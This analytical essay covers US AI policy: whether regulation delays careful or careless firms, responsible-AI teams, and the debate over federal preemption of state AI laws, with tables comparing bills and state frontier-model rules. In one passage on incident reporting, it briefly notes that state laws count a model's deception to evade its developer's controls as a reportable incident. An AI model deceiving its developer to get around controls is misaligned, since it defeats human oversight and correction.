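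Whether regulation delays careless companies or careful ones depends on enforcement. California stopped Cruise, which had misrepresented safety information, and allowed Waymo to continue. A regulator can delay careless companies if it inspects products and acts against bad ones. A rule that relies on each company's respect for the law delays the careful companies instead.

Holding products back also means learning less about them, as Gans argues for harms that appear only in use. But use alone isn't enough to learn how safe a product is. The driverless-car companies Cruise and Zoox drove on public roads for years, but without their mileage nobody can say how safe their cars were. IIHS considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Congress or a state could help researchers learn much more, without delaying deployment, by requiring every operator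 to publish its mileage.

Models with published weights limit what any delay can achieve, because users can remove the safeguards from downloaded copies. Suppose an open-weight model will match a leading commercial one eight months after the commercial model is ready. If the company launches at once, defenders have eight months to get used to the new abilities while the company can still watch for misuse and block accounts. If legal uncertainty delays the launch by six months, defenders have only two, unless the company gives them access in the meantime. But if the open-weight model is trained on the commercial model's answers, a later launch would also delay the open-weight model, and defenders would lose less time.

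### Safety work before a rule arrives

Regulation can improve safety without delaying deployment, by giving companies a reason to spend money on it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people in companies who work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar problems. It found that awareness of this work has grown and companies have made it more routine, but the people who do it still often lack training and support from their organisations.

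Deng and colleagues advise lawmakers to use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to encourage companies to build up their safety teams. A safety team that asks for two more engineers because the work is right has to compete with every other request for money. If a law will require the same work by a known date, the team can argue that hiring now avoids fines and a rushed job later. The experiment by Lee and colleagues is consistent with this, since reading about regulation made managers rate safety as more important.

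This evidence consists mostly of what people say. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people, and only two ran controlled experiments. About four in five included Americans, and only nine included anyone in Asia. People who work on responsible AI may also overrate how much an upcoming law helps them, because it raises the standing of their jobs. None of this evidence measures whether products caused less harm afterwards.

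A safety team can also use a rule as leverage only as long as managers believe the rule will last. Doubt about a federal rule led coal-plant owners in Texas to put off pollution controls. Similarly, when an AI company expects Congress or a court to cancel a state law, its managers can reasonably tell the safety team to wait for the decision.

A legal minimum can also help by changing what competitors have to spend. Tsoy finds that competition tends to push businesses that build on an AI model to spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profit, because each wants to lose fewer customers to accidents than its rivals do. The model's supplier has a weaker incentive. In an earlier economic model by Laufer and colleagues, with one supplier and one business customer, a weak safety rule could reduce total spending on safety. This effect disappears when Tsoy adds competition and bargaining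 over fees, whether the standard applies to the supplier or to the businesses that use the AI model.

A firm date makes such a minimum easier to plan for. Operators of companion chatbots in California already know when their child-safety assessments become compulsory, so their safety staff can ask for people and money now. In Colorado, the legislature replaced the law requiring impact assessments, and anyone who had hired staff for them then had to explain why the company no longer needed those employees.

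## The case for and against federal preemption

Supporters of federal preemption argue that one national rule would remove the differences between states and prevent reversals like Colorado's, where employers spent two years preparing for a law that the state then replaced. Members of Congress have proposed several versions of preemption since 2025, but Congress has passed none. The White House has tried to weaken state AI laws on its own authority.

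### From a ten-year moratorium to a new Congress

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that year's main budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict or regulate AI, but not laws that make AI easier to use. Supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

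Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republicans in Congress were seeking support for similar language by November. State politicians of both parties objected. Whitford (2025), in *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*, quotes James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, who called preemption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice". In December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, gave up trying to attach the language to the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that both attempts failed because their supporters offered no meaningful federal standard in return.

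President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws also lose the federal broadband money that doesn't go towards building networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

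An executive order instructs federal agencies. It can send government lawyers to court and, where Congress has allowed it, attach conditions to grants, but it can't repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. That takes a federal statute, a valid regulation made under a statute, or a court ruling. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, has made this argument against the order since the day after Trump signed it. EPIC made a similar objection in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted wherever it conflicted with federal rules.

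Congress then tried offering a federal standard. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him, and the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, helped persuade Trahan. The draft would block state laws on AI development for three years and require the largest developers to hire outside auditors every six months. Other House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and one safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

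In July its sponsors moved the rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A Senate group is working on its own version. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were still negotiating over who would run the safety tests, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The table shows where each measure stood in early December 2026.

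| Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Suspends most of them for ten years, later five | Senate struck it out in July 2025 |
| Language for the 2025 defence bill | Blocks their enforcement | House leaders dropped it in December 2025 |
| Executive Order 14365 | No direct effect; lawsuits and funding conditions | In force, with no ruling yet from the task force's lawsuits |
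| FTC policy statement | Argues that some conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal |
| Great American AI Act | Blocks laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Blocks three kinds of duty on frontier developers | No House vote; Trahan wants to let stricter state laws stand |
| Senate draft | Overrides state laws, extent unknown | No text published by mid-September |
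| SAFE AI Act | Lets states go further | Draft text released on December 2 |

House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive the elections but thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stand. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act, which the announcement describes as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office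 of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Trump could still veto such a law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In March his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### Moratorium, ceiling and floor

People use "preemption" for proposals that would do very different things. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, distinguishes a moratorium from preemption that replaces state rules with a federal one. The federal rule can set a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which is a national baseline that lets states adopt stronger protections. The centre gives the Clean Air Act as an example of a floor.

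New York and Illinois give frontier developers 72 hours to report a serious AI incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The June draft copies California's deadlines.

| Remedy | A developer's reporting duty | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium with no federal rule | None anywhere | What happens when it ends |
| Federal ceiling | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency, in every state | Which state laws it displaces |
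| Federal floor | The same, plus 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Which state laws count as stricter |

A federal ceiling can therefore weaken protection in some states and create it in others. New York would lose its shorter deadline, while residents of the many states with no frontier law would be covered by a federal one.

A federal floor lets states keep stricter laws, but it doesn't end fragmentation. American medical privacy law already works this way, and Miller and Tucker found that the stricter state laws slowed hospitals' adoption of electronic records. It can also be hard to tell which rule is stricter. New York's 72-hour deadline, for example, is stricter than the draft's for an ordinary incident but looser for an emergency. A developer might not know which deadline applied until a court decided whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

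Each proposal fits one of these types fairly well. The 2025 moratorium came with no federal rule, much like the 1993 law that ended state control of mobile phone rates, but the 1993 law was permanent. The Great American AI Act is a ceiling with a time limit. The FRONTIER Act was a ceiling in July, and the version Trahan described in November would be a floor.

### The argument for one national rule

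The case for preemption is that state AI rules differ enough to burden companies, that the burden delays useful products, that the delay harms the public more than it protects them, and that one federal rule would remove the problem. Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, present the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork and give developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The policy writers Adam Thierer and Kevin Frazier have argued for federal action since 2025, and Thierer lists some of their work in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*.

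The patchwork of AI rules exists, but it is much smaller than the usual count of bills suggests. A national retailer has about ten AI-specific duties in eight jurisdictions, and most had not taken effect by December 2026. Historically, that would not have been enough to justify federal preemption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank that studied earlier preemption laws, finds that differences between state laws rarely justify preemption by themselves, and that the industry must also serve a truly national market, in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice.

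The case for federal preemption is strong for frontier models, because a developer sells the same model everywhere and spends billions to build it. Hiring software is a closer call. Its vendors gain from selling one product nationwide, but each state has its own employment law and its own view of what an employer owes an applicant. Preemption is even harder to justify for rules on children's chatbots, since voters disagree about how far the government should intervene in children's use of a product.

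In *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, Thierer and Frazier also object to one state setting rules for the whole country. If companies follow California's rules everywhere, Texans live under laws made by legislators they can't vote for. That is a fair objection about democracy, but it conflicts with the complaint about fragmentation, because a company that applies the strictest rule in every state has one standard to meet. The company could still object that the standard is too strict or that the wrong people set it, and a strict federal law would address only the second objection.

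There is less evidence that divided rules delay useful AI. In theory, they should delay custom systems with large sunk costs but have very little effect on monthly subscriptions. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that divided federal oversight raises companies' costs and slows their growth, but they did not observe launch dates. No study yet shows that a state AI law made businesses adopt AI later. There is much stronger evidence that delay can do harm, from the years Americans waited for mobile phones and the crashes that driverless cars avoided. But federal agencies held up mobile phones, and the states that hold back driverless cars do so with traffic laws that require a driver. The June draft would not override rules on the use of AI products.

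That limit on the draft also weakens the last step of the argument. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) points out that the draft leaves most deployers outside its direct scope and would block only state laws that specifically regulate model development. The FRONTIER Act would likewise preserve state rules for companies that use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' own purchasing rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The retailer would keep all ten of its duties under either bill, because they all concern how it uses AI on customers, applicants or shoppers.

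The Great American AI Act would preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, as the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes. Those laws bind very few companies and already resemble one another closely. The 2025 moratorium would have done far more to reduce the patchwork, because it would have lifted most of the retailer's duties, but only one senator voted to keep it.

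Federal rules for frontier developers might not speed up releases either. California's law mostly requires documents, which developers can publish the day they release a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The Senate draft would let the government block the release of some unsafe models. Developers that want uniform rules may have to accept a federal regulator with more power to stop their work than any of the three states has.

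The Institute for Law & AI regards that power as a reason to amend the June draft, not reject it. It argues that the government can now act against frontier companies only under old, legally doubtful powers that give the companies no due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would get an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. This is a good argument for a federal law, but Congress could create the same procedure without displacing any state law. The procedure is tied to preemption for political reasons, since Obernolte wanted preemption and Trahan wanted safety rules.

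### The argument for leaving states free

Opponents of preemption point out that states have enacted hundreds of AI laws while Congress has passed little beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act. ABC News found in June 2026 that states were regulating more, six months after Trump's order told them to stop. Republican states are also passing AI laws. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the order overrides voters from California to South Dakota. Whittaker's *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, written for Third Way, calls preemption the Republican Party's biggest internal divide on technology, because many members of Congress don't want to overrule their own states.

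However, some state and local AI laws have had little practical effect. Compliance with New York City's audit rule has been low, and Colorado replaced its broad law before it applied. Carnegie's reading of history also offers supporters of preemption some comfort. It finds that Congress has often responded quickly when states pushed too far, so the current inaction may partly reflect how little most companies have had to do so far.

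A second argument is that state laws serve as experiments for later federal ones. Congress's June draft took its definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, and its provisions for published safety frameworks and release reports, largely from state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. But when it was written, there were few results to learn from. California's law had been in force for five months, New York's does not take effect until January 2027, and the first Illinois audits are due in 2028. To learn from a state law, someone also has to measure its effects and compare them with outcomes in states without the rule. Driverless car laws come closest to allowing this. The comparison is difficult for frontier AI laws, because a developer that changes its safety practices for California changes them for everyone.

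The strongest argument against preemption is that state laws are the only binding rules in some fields. No federal statute requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework or report dangerous incidents. The June 2026 executive order on AI security created only a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release. Twelve states regulate companion chatbots, but no general federal law does. General laws on negligence and fraud would still apply under a moratorium, but they mostly allow people to sue after an injury. California's chatbot rule, by contrast, will require an assessment before launch.

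This argument counts against a moratorium, but it counts against a federal ceiling only where the federal rule is weaker than state law. Whether it is weaker can depend on definitions, as the changes between the June draft and the FRONTIER Act show. Under the state laws, a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls is a reportable incident. The June draft left this out. The FRONTIER Act restored it in July, but only for deception that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to look for it. Both federal bills go further on audits than California and New York, which require none.

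The FRONTIER Act would also keep some of the benefit of having several enforcers. State attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' incident reports and audits, and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. California's suspension of Cruise showed the value of a second agency, and having federal and state agencies enforce a single rule could provide a similar check without making developers satisfy two sets of requirements. But if a federal duty proved too weak, states still couldn't add their own in the fields the bill covers.

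The weakest reason to oppose preemption is that the patchwork slows AI down. Legal uncertainty mostly delays costly projects at hospitals and employers. It barely affects developers' internal use of their models, where some of the most worrying incidents have happened. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could cover internal use, and it would respond to evidence about a particular model. People who want time to deal with dangerous AI therefore have more reason to ask for that kind of power than for fifty different rules on chatbots. But they would have to trust the Secretary of Commerce to use it, and the bill would make such orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

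### How preemption creates doubt of its own

A temporary ban on state laws postpones the uncertainty about which rules will apply. Suppose Congress suspended state rules on hiring software for three years. If the employer spent 100 on custom software, the software would earn 20 a year during the ban, and its value afterward would again depend on whether the state chose the light rule or the strict one.

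| Time left before the ban ends | Invest now | Wait until it ends | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 22.3 | 11.3 | Invest now |
| Two years | 12.6 | 12.4 | Invest now, barely |
| One year | 1.8 | 13.6 | Wait |

The ban brings forward projects that start early in its term and delays those that start in its last year. Employers would hesitate again as its expiry date approached, when Congress would probably be arguing over an extension. Gulen and Ion included tax provisions about to expire in their measure of policy uncertainty for much the same reason.

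The Great American AI Act would have the same effect on frontier developers, whose suspended state duties could return after three years on top of the federal ones. A time limit still has advantages. Carnegie notes that Congress has rarely settled the division between federal and state power at once, and a fixed date forces it to look at the evidence again. If the date falls after the first few rounds of audits, Congress will know more than it does now. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no expiry date. Without one, developers can plan with more certainty, but Congress loses that reason to revisit the subject.

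Even permanent preemption would leave disputes about which laws it covers. In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a chatbot law would probably survive the June draft if it regulates how a company offers its chatbot to the public. But a court might treat the law as regulating development if it makes the company change how it trains or tests the underlying model. A smaller ambiguity in the FRONTIER Act is that it would bar "new" duties on developers, yet its sponsors want it to displace California's law, which dates from 2025. The bill would also give Commerce 180 days to write three sets of detailed rules, so developers would not know the minimum contents of a safety framework when the bill passed. Companies and regulators fought over one part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 for nearly a decade.

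The executive order adds uncertainty without the prospect of a clear national rule. A ruling against one state's law would bind only that state, and the lawsuit may take years or end early if the legislature changes the law, as happened in Colorado. Until then, the law stays in force unless a judge suspends it. A careful employer complies, while a less careful one bets that the federal government will win. Coal-plant owners facing similar uncertainty over the Clean Air Interstate Rule delayed buying scrubbers. The threat to broadband money puts pressure on legislators without changing companies' duties, though it may make the next state law harder to predict.

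### Uniform rules without Congress

States can also align their laws by copying one another, and they have largely done so in regulating frontier developers. The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and define a catastrophe similarly. The remaining differences are fairly easy to list.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
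|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty for a violation | $1 million | $3 million if repeated | $3 million if repeated |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Regular filings on ownership | No | Yes | Yes |

A developer that reports every serious incident within 24 hours meets all the deadlines. The Illinois audit costs the most, but the auditor's report on a model sold nationwide also covers that model in California. The differences in penalties don't change what the developer has to do. This kind of uniformity leaves states their power to act, and a state that thinks the common text is too weak can change it.

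That freedom also makes the agreement fragile. Any of the three legislatures could amend its law next year, and developers have no guarantee that a fourth state will use the same wording. States have had more trouble copying one another's laws on companion chatbots because the parties disagree about age checks and parental supervision, and better drafting is unlikely to resolve that disagreement.

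A more formal method is a model statute. Nearly every state adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a common text on business transactions, within about fifteen years of its publication in 1952. AI changes too fast for that timetable, but states could agree on smaller pieces, such as one incident form or one format for the risk assessment of hiring software. They could also accept each other's paperwork. If Illinois recognised a federal audit and Colorado accepted an assessment that an employer had written for California, companies would do the work once, and each state could keep its own penalties and its own rules on what employers must tell applicants.

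Such agreements would help the retailer more than the bills now before Congress, because they could cover hiring notices, chatbot disclosures and the other duties that those bills leave alone. But the agreements would work only if legislators cared about small differences in wording, and a legislator who wants credit for a new law has little reason to copy another state's text exactly. Companies could give legislators more reason to do so. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill in the hope of a de facto national standard, and a trade association could likewise endorse a common hiring notice without waiting for Congress.
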